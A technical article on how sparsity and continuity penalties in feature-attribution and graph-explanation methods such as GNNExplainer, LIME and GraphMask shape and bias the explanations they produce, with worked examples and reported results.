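# Sparsity and continuity assumptions in feature-attribution and subgraph explanations

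## What do masks and explanatory subgraphs claim about a model?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input, such as a word in a text or a pixel in an image, for its role in the result. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues write any such explanation as a list of numbers, one per input part. They note that some methods keep only a subset of the parts and reset the rest to a neutral baseline. The counterpart for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, is subgraph selection, where the method picks out a few nodes or edges as the reason for the prediction.

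Many of these methods use a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one per input part, that sets how much of each part reaches the model. A hard mask allows only 0 and 1, while a soft mask also allows values in between. Many methods also favor small masks over large ones, and masks whose selected parts are adjacent over masks whose selected parts are scattered. These preferences make explanations easier to read. It is less clear whether they also make explanations less accurate when the model relies on many parts or on parts that are far apart.

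### A review, a photograph and a molecule

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two neural networks together to rate beers from written reviews. The first, a generator, picks words out of the review. The second, an encoder, predicts the rating from those words alone. In a review that gave a beer five stars for its look, the generator picked "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the "rationale", the term for the selected words. The generator learned from the ratings, without examples of correct rationales.

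In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) studied a trained image classifier without changing it. Their method learns a mask over the image and blurs the areas where the mask is low, to find the smallest region whose blurring sharply lowers the object's score. In a photograph of a truck, the method selected the upper half of the vehicle. Blurring a box placed using that mask greatly reduced the truck score. Blurring the back bumper, which a rival method had highlighted, raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

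A graph neural network (GNN) gives every node a list of numbers and revises it in rounds. In a molecule, the list might start as a code for the atom's chemical element. In each round, the network computes a message along every edge from the current numbers at its two ends. It then combines the messages arriving at each node, for instance by averaging them, and uses the result and the node's old numbers to compute its new ones. After three rounds, a node's numbers depend only on what is within three steps of it. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the numbers of all its nodes. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the various GNN designs as different choices of these message, combination and update steps.

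*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) puts a mask on the edges of such a graph, where a low value weakens the messages along that edge. One of its datasets holds 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a species of bacterium. For a molecule in the mutagenic class, the mask picked out a carbon ring and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associate with mutation.

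The photograph and the molecule are cases of post-hoc explanation, in which the explainer is applied after training and the model stays fixed. The beer-rating system is self-explaining, since selecting words is a step in the prediction itself. The encoder receives only the selected words, so the others cannot affect its output directly. But the generator reads the whole review before selecting the words, and the rationale does not show how it chose them.

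### The objective they share

All three methods are variations on one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{m}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(m\odot x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_i |m_i|\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_{i\sim j}|m_i-m_j|$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ the model and $m$ the mask. The masked input is $m\odot x$, in which a blank or a baseline replaces each part with $m_i=0$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction on the masked input is from the target $y$, which is usually the model's original prediction (Lei and colleagues use the reviewer's own rating). The second term is the size penalty, which increases with every part kept. The third is the continuity penalty, which increases with differences between neighbours, written $i\sim j$, such as consecutive words or adjacent pixels. The method's designer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

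Lei and colleagues use both penalties almost exactly in this form, with a hard mask. A phrase in the middle of a text adds two transitions, one at each end, however long it is, while two separate words add four. Fong and Vedaldi use a soft mask and a slightly different measure of the differences between pixels, and they define two versions of the problem. In the "preservation game", the mask keeps as little of the image as it can while keeping the score high. In the "deletion game", which the truck example uses, the mask removes as little as it can to bring the score down, so the size penalty applies to the part removed.

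Ying and colleagues penalise the size of an explanation but include no continuity term. When the task is to classify a single node, the explanation is mostly connected anyway, because an edge that cannot pass messages to that node cannot affect its prediction. This no longer holds when the task is to classify a whole graph. For cases like chemistry, where the expected answer is one functional group, they suggest keeping only the largest connected piece of what the mask selects. A method can therefore impose connectivity after the optimisation, without including it in the formula.

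The loss needs a size penalty to rule out a mask that keeps the whole input. If the weights on the size and continuity penalties are both zero, the loss measures only departure from the original prediction, and a mask of all ones scores a perfect zero because it leaves the input unchanged. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* that the whole graph is sure to give the same prediction but conveys nothing as an explanation. A continuity penalty alone would not help, because an all-ones mask has no differences between neighbours.

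A second argument for restricting masks is that it can make explanations more accurate. When Fong and Vedaldi let masks take any shape, the optimisation found patterns that happened to fool the classifier. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp artefacts to the sky while leaving the object unchanged. Smooth masks cannot easily produce such patterns, and any case against continuity penalties has to address this.

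### Four standards for an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is the explanation's agreement with the reason people expect or have annotated. To show why the distinction matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending along with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning, which they suggest may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

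By that standard, some impressive numbers measure plausibility instead. In the beer study, 96% of the words selected for a beer's appearance fell in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, against 81% for a baseline built on attention weights. This encouraging result shows that the selected words are the ones a person would point to, but not how the system arrived at them.

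The other two standards, sufficiency and necessity, are tests one can run on the model. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the parts outside it are changed or removed, and necessary if the prediction changes when the parts inside it are changed or removed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both precisely. Let $S$ be the selected parts, and let $f_S(x)$ be the average prediction when those parts keep their values and random draws from a reference distribution replace the rest. Then $S$ is sufficient, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if $f_S(x)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the original prediction $f(x)$. It is necessary if randomising $S$ and keeping everything else brings the average prediction within $\epsilon$ of the model's average for a fully random input. This is a demanding form of necessity, because removing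 $S$ must take away all the model's information, whereas Tan and colleagues require only that the predicted label change.

In logic, if x is sufficient for y, then y is necessary for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not carry over to causes, since x can be a necessary cause of y without y being a sufficient cause of x. A spark may be necessary for a fire, but the fire did not cause the spark. Sufficiency and necessity are also easy to confuse when describing a result. Fong and Vedaldi call the upper half of the truck "minimally sufficient", though they found it with the deletion game, which tests necessity.

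A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review negative if it contains "awful" or "dreadful", and positive otherwise. The review reads, "The soup was awful and the service dreadful."

| Selected words | Label if only these stay | Label if only these go |
|---|---|---|
| awful | negative | negative |
| dreadful | negative | negative |
| awful, dreadful | negative | positive |
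| soup | positive | negative |

"Awful" is sufficient but not necessary, and so is "dreadful". Only the pair is both. All three selections have zero loss, so with $\lambda_2 = 0$ the objective equals $\lambda_1$ for either single word and $2\lambda_1$ for the pair. Minimizing it with any positive $\lambda_1$ therefore favors a single word over the pair, but the two words tie.

Scoring the words one at a time does no better. Removing either "awful" or "dreadful" alone leaves the label unchanged, so a method that scores each word by its removal gives zero to the only two words that matter. Jacovi and Goldberg trace heat-map explanations to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and it fails here. This pattern is called overdetermination in the literature on causation, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic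 Explanation* (2026) gives the standard example of two simultaneous fatal shots.

A feature can just as easily be necessary without being sufficient. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". For a good hate speech detector, the word "women" should be close to necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but far from sufficient, since mentioning women is not hateful. The paper therefore gives each word two scores. Necessity is roughly how often the label changes when a language model rewrites that word, sometimes along with others, and sufficiency is how often the label stays the same when the language model rewrites other words.

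Two-cause cases also occur in real classifiers. In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues searched for every separate set of words that was enough on its own to produce a prediction. Their procedure masks the least important word repeatedly until none are left, then restores words in reverse order until the prediction returns. The restored words form one sufficient set, which the procedure hides before repeating the search on the remaining words. For one beer review that a model had rated positive for aroma, it found three sets with no word in common. An explainer that stopped at the first would have reported perhaps a third of the grounds for the prediction. Even this procedure can miss some grounds because the sets cannot share words, so two reasons that depend on the same word would show up as one. Outside text, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for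 the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the smallest set of obstacles that still makes a vehicle crash, and notes that a scene can contain several such sets.

A one-word explanation of the restaurant review is true as a claim that the word is sufficient for the label, but false as a claim that it is necessary. A reader who sees one highlighted word may well conclude that deleting it would change the label. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary. On its measure, a single edge scores zero as an explanation of why a classifier found "at least one edge" in a triangle. That seems harsh, since the edge is sufficient, but the score does reflect that either of the other two edges would also have been enough.

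Requiring necessity does not remove the need for a size limit, though. Tan and colleagues use the example of a molecule whose mutagenic part is nitrobenzene, a carbon ring carrying an NO₂ group. Searching for sufficiency alone returned the nitrobenzene plus stray edges from other rings. Searching for necessity alone returned just three edges, whose removal breaks the structure but which are too few to show it. Tan and colleagues describe the first subgraph as sufficient but not necessary. Each stray edge is unnecessary on its own, but the subgraph as a whole passes their test for necessity, because deleting it also deletes the nitrobenzene. The whole input passes both tests too, unless the model gives a blank input the same label.

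### Three meanings of "continuity"

In this literature, "continuity" has more than one meaning. Lei and colleagues use it to mean that neighbouring parts are selected together, as phrases or patches. It can also mean that mask values may be fractions. A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, too many to try one by one, so Ying and colleagues use a continuous relaxation, in which they replace each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, adjust the numbers by gradient descent, and discard the low ones at the end. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, warn that the fractional values can bring new meaning or noise into the graph. The two senses of continuity are independent. The beer rationales have a continuity penalty and a hard mask, GNNExplainer has a soft mask and no continuity penalty, and the image masks have both a soft mask and a continuity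 penalty.

The remaining sense is that similar inputs should get similar explanations, a property usually called robustness or stability. It concerns how a method behaves across inputs, while the other two senses, which are the subject here, shape each individual mask. Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested eight GNN explainers on ten tasks, producing about two million explanations, and found that several widely used methods were highly stable but scored badly on a separate measure of pertinence.

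An assumption biases an explanation when it changes which of the model's real reasons the explanation shows. A size penalty introduces bias if it removes "dreadful", which is one of those reasons, but not if it removes "soup", which isn't. A continuity penalty that adds the words between "awful" and "dreadful" pads the explanation without hiding any reasons, but it introduces bias if it discards either word for standing alone.

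Showing this for a real model requires independent knowledge of what its predictions depend on. The usual substitute is a dataset with a planted cause, such as the synthetic graphs in the GNNExplainer study, where 80 small "house" shapes are attached to a random network and determine the labels of their nodes. The planted cause determines the correct label, but a trained model may still predict that label from something else.

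## Why do methods penalise size, and what does an L1 penalty remove?

The usual argument for small explanations is that people can understand them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect a user to understand it, even if they can see every weight. In one of their examples, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. But for one post, the short list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A list of two hundred words would also have included the unrelated words, but fewer people would have noticed them.

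*Learning to Explain* (2018), which introduced a method called L2X, scores a selection of features by its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the selected features reduce uncertainty about that output. Adding a feature can never lower this score, so L2X needs a size limit to exclude the whole input as an answer, just as the mask objective does.

Many authors also believe that only a few parts of the input matter to the model's prediction. Ying and colleagues describe their edge selection as denoising, because a GNN combines important and unimportant messages, and the unimportant ones can dilute the signal. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) divides every graph into an explanatory subgraph and a remainder of "task-irrelevant" edges. If this belief is true of a given model, a size penalty removes little that matters.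 But the penalty produces small explanations even when the belief is false, so getting a small explanation is not evidence for the belief.

### Caps, sums and counts

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. For text, it deletes random subsets of the words, records the classifier's output each time, and fits one weight per word, giving more influence to samples that resemble the original text. At most $K$ words may have a nonzero weight. For images, the units are patches of similar pixels, and one example uses $K=10$. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the weights, and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that $K$ could be as large as the user can handle, so it need not match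 the number of words the classifier uses.

L2X fixes the number too. It trains one network to select features and a second to reproduce the original model's output from the selection. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) writes the problem as

$$\max_{S}\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|=k,$$

where $X_S$ are the selected features, $Y$ is the output and $I$ is mutual information. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) likewise describes the selection as having exactly $k$ features, with zeros in place of the rest. With $k=10$, a prediction that rests on one word comes with nine words of padding, and a prediction that rests on thirty loses twenty.

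GNNExplainer limits explanation size with both a cap and a penalty. Ying and colleagues state the problem with a maximum subgraph size $K_M$, but the objective they optimise adds 0.005 times the sum of the mask values. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) identifies that sum as an L1 norm, since mask values are never negative. Ying and colleagues apply the cap after the optimisation, by looking for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$. They set $K_M$ to 10 on real data and to the size of the planted motif on synthetic data, so the synthetic subgraphs they display are about the right size by construction. This affects their accuracy scores less, because they calculate those scores by comparing the mask values of edges inside and outside the motif.

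Luo and colleagues' method, PGExplainer, trains a single network on many graphs to score their edges, and it also has an L1 size term, to make explanations "compact and succinct". As printed, the term applies to the raw score of each edge, which can be negative and which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Taken literally, it would pull every edge towards a probability of one half. The stated aim only makes sense if the penalty falls on the edge weights themselves, as it does in the alternative they offer for cases with a known budget $B$:

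$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i m_i-B\Big).$$

This budget term is zero until the total mask exceeds $B$, whereas an L1 penalty adds as much for the first edge as for the last. Luo and colleagues left the budget term out of their experiments.

An L0 penalty counts the parts with a nonzero mask value, whatever its size. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) uses one in its method, GraphMask. GraphMask counts edges separately in each layer of the GNN, so an edge can be kept in the first layer and removed in the second. It minimises the count while keeping the change in the model's output within a tolerance $\beta$. The designer chooses this tolerance, whereas GNNExplainer's designer chooses the size of the penalty per edge.

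*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) still uses the L1 recipe to explain how GNNs predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It penalises the size of the mask, adds an entropy term that pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1, and cites GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as precedents. It also repeats the belief that only a small subset of edges contributes significantly to an answer.

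Their results partly support it. As they raised the budget from 25 to 1,000 edges, the subgraphs became steadily better at recovering the correct answer. Even 1,000 edges is a small number, under 0.4% of the 272,115 training facts in one of their datasets. But a reader shown only 25 edges would have missed useful evidence. Some of the improvement may also come from larger subgraphs being more like the graphs on which the GNN was trained.

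### Which parts survive an L1 penalty

Raising one mask value by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\lambda\delta$ to an L1 penalty. The change pays only if it lowers the loss by more than that. Write $g_i=-\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial m_i$ for the marginal gain of part $i$, the rate at which the loss falls as $m_i$ rises with the rest of the mask held fixed. At the optimum,

$$m_i=0\Rightarrow g_i\le\lambda,\qquad 0<m_i<1\Rightarrow g_i=\lambda,\qquad m_i=1\Rightarrow g_i\ge\lambda.$$

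Suppose a model's output is 1, of which one large feature supplies 0.5 and ten small features supply 0.05 each. The loss is half the squared shortfall from 1, so the problem is

$$\min_{0\le m_i\le1}\;\tfrac12\Big(1-0.5\,m_0-0.05\sum_{i=1}^{10}m_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=0}^{10}m_i.$$

If the shortfall is $r$, the marginal gain is $0.5r$ for the large feature and $0.05r$ for each small one. With $\lambda=0.03$ and the large feature fully kept, the shortfall is 0.5 and each small feature has a gain of 0.025, which is less than $\lambda$, so all ten drop out. Together they contribute as much to the output as the large feature, but keeping them takes ten times as much mask.

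At $\lambda=0.01$, including more of the small features is worthwhile until the shortfall falls to 0.2, where their gain equals $\lambda$. The masked output is then 0.8, with 0.5 from the large feature and 0.3 from the small ones, whose mask values sum to 6.

| $\lambda$ | Mask on the large feature | Total mask on the ten small ones | Output from the masked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
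| 0.01 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The mask is identical for every $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.25, so someone who varied the penalty tenfold would find the explanation stable and might conclude that the model uses one feature. At $\lambda=0.03$, the large feature would also be the only one selected if the ten small features contributed nothing and the model's output were 0.5, though its mask would then be 0.88. The two cases are easier to tell apart by the output from the masked input, which falls 50% short of the original when the small features matter and 12% short when they do not. It therefore makes sense to report that shortfall alongside the mask. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest that LIME could estimate how well its linear model fits the sampled outputs and show the user the result.

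The objective does not determine how the total mask of 6 is divided among the ten small features. Its value is the same whether six of them have a mask of 1 and the other four a mask of 0, or all ten have a mask of 0.6. Gradient descent that starts from equal values will end at 0.6 for each, and a cut-off of 0.5 then keeps all ten while a cut-off of 0.7 keeps none. From random starting values, it will end at a different division. *Learning to Explain* has the same kind of tie in one of its proofs, where any way of choosing among equally informative subsets counts as optimal.

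The value 0.6 is also an example of shrinkage, the tendency of an L1 penalty to reduce the values it does not remove. The model uses each of the ten features in full, so 0.6 reflects the penalty on the mask rather than partial use of the feature. LIME's least-squares refit corrects the shrinkage in the weights of the words that the lasso kept. The refit cannot restore the words that the lasso dropped, and it can attribute their effect to the words it kept if they tend to appear in the same samples.

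Penalising or capping the number of features avoids fractional values, but it still omits features and can leave ties. An L0 penalty of 0.01 per feature keeps the large feature and any six of the small ones, with 210 equally good ways to pick the six. A strict cap of seven features gives the same 210 selections. Raising the L0 penalty to 0.03 leaves only the large feature.

GNNExplainer's coefficient of 0.005 is smaller, though its loss is on a different scale. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, so an edge is worth keeping only if it adds more than 0.005 to $\log p$, which is a relative increase in $p$ of about 0.5%. Suppose a prediction with $p=0.90$ depends on a hundred edges, each of which adds 0.004 to $\log p$. All hundred fall below the threshold, and dropping them lowers $p$ to about 0.60.

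### Selections from trained networks

The model in that example is simple enough to solve by hand. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a test with a trained GNN for which they also knew which edges mattered. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes and coloured edges, and the GNN learned to decide without error whether edges of one colour outnumbered edges of another. Comparing the two counts requires every edge of both colours, and edges of any other colour are irrelevant.

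| Method | Share of selected edges that the GNN uses | Share of used edges that the method selects |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest removable set | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

GNNExplainer selected no irrelevant edges, but it missed five out of every six relevant ones. If the answer is that red edges outnumber blue ones, a single red edge is the smallest selection that gives the same answer. If red edges do not outnumber blue ones, an empty graph gives the right answer and incurs no size penalty. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias: a search that starts from the answer finds a small graph that happens to reproduce it, whether or not the model reached the answer that way.

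The last two rows use the same L0 penalty, so penalising size does not alone explain the failure. In the last row, one small network, trained on many graphs, selects which edges to keep. Its only inputs for each edge are the message and the states of the two nodes at that point in the computation, so it cannot single out one particular red edge as sufficient. Any rule that drops red edges in general would make the count wrong on other graphs. The penalty caused the failure when the method could fit the selection to one known answer, as GNNExplainer does.

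Schlichtkrull and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a three-layer question-answering GNN, where the true reasons for the predictions are unknown. When they fitted GraphMask to each example separately, 91.0% of the edges it kept were in the top layer and 0.4% were in the bottom layer. Yet removing the bottom layer's edges lowered the model's accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer's. When they trained GraphMask across examples instead, just over half of the edges it kept were in the bottom layer.

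An L1 penalty can also fail to select at all. In *SIR*, Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained robots on simulated kitchen tasks. Their system turns each camera image into a graph of the objects in view, drops the objects it scores as unimportant, and chooses the robot's movements from the rest. They report that L0, L1 and L2 penalties were all unusable, as was an information bottleneck, which limits how much the selection reveals about the whole input, because each method kept either every object or none. They give no figures for these runs.

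They attribute this to the data, in which the objects' positions were strongly correlated or did not matter to the task, so no object was much more useful than another. They add that hard masks made the optimisation more difficult. The rule for marginal gains may explain why the result would be all or nothing. If every object has about the same gain, and that gain changes little as others are added, then either all the gains exceed $\lambda$ or none do. The ten small features avoid this only because their gain falls as the shortfall shrinks.

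Mattes and colleagues' solution was to force a ranking. One added loss spreads the objects' scores evenly between 0 and 1, another steers the scores towards objects relevant to the instruction, and the system keeps the top $k$, with $k$ set by hand for each task. This improved control, with an average success rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.0% for the full graph and 9.6% for learned removal without the even spread of scores. As an explanation, though, a forced ranking can mislead, because it selects $k$ objects even when there is no real basis for choosing among them. On some tasks the robot's own base and gripper stayed in the selection from one training run to the next, while the other objects seemed to change arbitrarily. Mattes and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot is exploiting biases in the data. That finding is useful, but it took several training runs to see, and in a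 single graph the arbitrary objects would have looked like reasons for the robot's actions.

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, object to L1 on different grounds. Their method, LAX, produces a soft mask over the picture using a small module added to a trained image classifier. They say L1 is effective "to some extent" but often gives masks that are less sharp and harder to interpret, which is what shrinkage would produce. They report no experiment comparing the two penalties.

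Instead of using an L1 penalty, LAX converts the mask values into shares that sum to 1 and penalises their entropy, which is high when the shares are spread evenly over the image and low when a few pixels dominate. A completely blank mask gets the same penalty as a completely full one, since both are perfectly even. The penalty does not penalise size itself, but it still penalises spread-out evidence, because a mask with two equally strong spots has a higher entropy than a mask with one.

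The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, are consistent with that. Singh and colleagues compared LAX with Grad-CAM, an older method that derives its heatmap from gradients. As they revealed pixels in order of importance, the classifier's average accuracy was 0.739 with LAX's ranking and 0.637 with Grad-CAM's. As they deleted pixels in the same order, where lower accuracy is better, it was 0.581 with LAX and 0.384 with Grad-CAM. LAX's regions were thus closer to sufficient but further from necessary. Singh and colleagues suggest that the photographs contain several informative regions, in which case LAX's more concentrated mask left some of them out.

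### When the reasons really are few

A size penalty removes only noise when the model depends on very little of its input, which also happens. Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask, trained across examples, to a system that labels who did what to whom in a sentence. GraphMask discarded 96% of the GNN's messages, and the system's score fell by only 0.62%. This system also had a separate component that read the sentence word by word. A version with only a GNN needed 16% of its messages. In both cases, an explanation that showed every message would have made it hard to see which ones mattered.

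Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, argue most directly for noise removal. They assume that a graph's edges and features may be noisy, and apply L1 and entropy penalties to both while training the GNN. On synthetic graphs with known answers, their method identified the important edges and features more precisely than the alternatives, by up to 0.241 on average. However, the feature test was easy. Each method had to name 40 of the 50 node features, and 40 were informative, so random guessing would have been right 80% of the time.

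Lin and colleagues' GNN learns its task through the mask, so the penalty affects what the network relies on. If the network learns to do without an edge, an explanation that leaves out that edge is accurate. GNNExplainer applies its penalty after training, so the penalty can change only the explanation.

For the lasso itself, statisticians have worked out when the selected features are the right ones. Suppose the data follow a linear model, $y=X\beta+\text{noise}$, where only the features in a set $S$ have nonzero weights. The lasso recovers $S$ with high probability under these conditions:

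- $S$ is small relative to the number of samples. With $p$ features in all, the samples needed grow roughly as $|S|\log p$.
- No feature in $S$ is a linear combination of the others in $S$.
- No irrelevant feature is too good a substitute for the relevant ones. For every $j$ outside $S$,

$$\big|\,x_j^{\top}X_S\,(X_S^{\top}X_S)^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\,\big|<1.$$

- $\lambda$ is large enough to suppress the noise, and every nonzero weight is large enough to survive that $\lambda$.

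The formula describes a regression of the irrelevant feature on the relevant ones. Each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of the matching true weight, and the sum of these products must be less than 1 in absolute value. Suppose two relevant features both have positive weights, and an irrelevant feature equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.6 times the second plus some noise. The sum is 1.2, and the lasso tends to select the irrelevant feature because a weight of 1 on it can roughly replace a weight of 0.6 on each relevant feature, which lowers the L1 penalty.

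LIME has some control over these conditions because it generates its own samples. It can draw thousands of them and vary the words independently enough that none is a close substitute for another. In the restaurant review with "awful" and "dreadful", many samples contain one of the words without the other, so both receive a positive weight, and any $K$ of two or more leaves room for both. However, LIME cannot guarantee that a linear model will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

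A mask fitted to a single prediction is much further from meeting these conditions. The eleven-feature problem has one equation and eleven unknowns, and all eleven features are relevant, so the relevant set is far too large for the data. With a GNN, the loss is not linear in the mask, and the lasso guarantees do not carry over. Every method that uses an L1 penalty, including LIME, has difficulty with the requirement on weak effects, because a $\lambda$ high enough to remove noise also removes any real effect of about the same size.

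## What happens when selected parts must be neighbours?

A continuity penalty for selecting a part depends on whether the method has also selected its neighbours, whereas a size penalty is the same wherever the part lies. For images, the continuity penalty is usually the total variation of the mask, which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels. For text, Lei and colleagues combine it with a size penalty, a combination statisticians call the fused lasso. For graphs, some methods penalise differences between edges that share a node, and others consider only connected subgraphs.

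### The price of an isolated word

Lei and colleagues charge $\lambda_1$ for every selected word and $\lambda_2$ for every transition between selected and unselected words. An isolated word in the middle of a text therefore adds $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$, while a word that extends an existing run adds only $\lambda_1$. Now suppose that $g$ words lie between two selected words and have no effect on the prediction. Selecting them too adds $g\lambda_1$ but removes two transitions, so it lowers the total whenever

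$$g\lambda_1<2\lambda_2.$$

In the beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2=2\lambda_1$. An isolated word then costs five times as much as a word that extends a run, and it pays to fill any gap of up to three words. Here is what that does to "not" and "good", if the model needs both words and nothing between them:

| Phrase | Words in the gap | Penalty with the gap left open | Penalty with the gap filled |
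|---|---|---|---|
| not very good | 1 | $10\lambda_1$ | $7\lambda_1$ |
| not by any means good | 3 | $10\lambda_1$ | $9\lambda_1$ |
| not what I would call good | 4 | $10\lambda_1$ | $10\lambda_1$ |
| not the kind of beer I would call good | 7 | $10\lambda_1$ | $13\lambda_1$ |

The filler in "not by any means good" is harmless, and most people would rather read the whole phrase than "not … good". But if a model relies on "dark" and "sweet" in "dark, flat and sweet", the continuity penalty causes "flat" to be selected too, so it looks like a reason. The encoder does not need the filler, because Lei and colleagues chose a type of network that can learn from combinations of non-consecutive words.

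The penalty can also remove words. Selecting "good" alone adds $5\lambda_1$ to the penalty, and selecting a distant "not" as well adds another $5\lambda_1$, compared with $\lambda_1$ if there were no continuity term. With $\lambda_1=0.0003$, the middle of the three values used for the beer reviews, $5\lambda_1$ is equivalent to a squared error of 0.0015 on ratings scaled from 0 to 1. Omitting a "not" that changes the rating by two stars would add about a hundred times that much error, so the word will stay unless other words already convey the low rating. Weaker cues are more likely to be dropped. An isolated word that would correct the last remaining error in a prediction is worth selecting only if that error exceeds about 0.19 stars, compared with about 0.09 stars for a word next to a selected phrase.

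Lei and colleagues' results do not show how often either effect occurs. Most filler also counts as correct in their 96% precision for appearance, because it lies in the same sentences. In a second task, finding similar questions on a help forum, they tried $\lambda_2=0$ and two positive values but did not report the results separately.

They included the continuity term so that the selected words would form phrases. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) kept both terms in a later text system, replacing the penalty per word with a target share of words, and likewise justified them as making rationales intelligible to people. These arguments concern readability, but a fluent phrase may not affect the encoder in the way its meaning to a reader would suggest, especially since networks trained together can use the choice of words as a hidden code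 for the label.

### Paragraphs from human-rights cases

The readability argument is weaker when each unit already makes sense alone. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, tested the continuity term on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case sets out its facts chronologically in numbered paragraphs, about 25 on average. One paragraph might give the applicant's year of birth and another describe a beating by police. The model uses these facts to predict which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant accused a state of violating.

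The system encodes each paragraph with BERT, a pretrained language model, and then adds context from the other paragraphs. It scores every paragraph, keeps those above 0.5, and classifies the case from their encodings. A size term pulls the share of paragraphs kept towards 30%, about the share that the judges cite in their decisions. Chalkidis and colleagues also used the cited paragraphs as reference rationales.

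They expected continuity not to help, and compared three weights for it on 1,000 development cases, with five training runs for each weight. R-precision in this table is the share of the $k$ paragraphs the model was most confident about that are correct, where $k$ is the number of paragraphs in the reference rationale. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Continuity weight | Classification F1 | Share of paragraphs kept | Rationale F1 | R-precision |
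|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 31.7% ± 1.1 | 35.9 ± 4.7 | 39.0 ± 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 73.2 ± 0.8 | 31.3% ± 2.5 | 30.9 ± 6.9 | 34.1 ± 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 49.4% ± 20.6 | 26.1 ± 8.2 | 23.9 ± 1.6 |

The smaller weight made little clear difference, given how much the runs varied. (Another table in the paper gives the two rationale scores for the first row in the opposite order. If that order is correct, R-precision dropped by less than two points at 0.01.) The larger weight lowered R-precision further, to below the 30.7 that random selections scored on the test cases, even though classification hardly changed.

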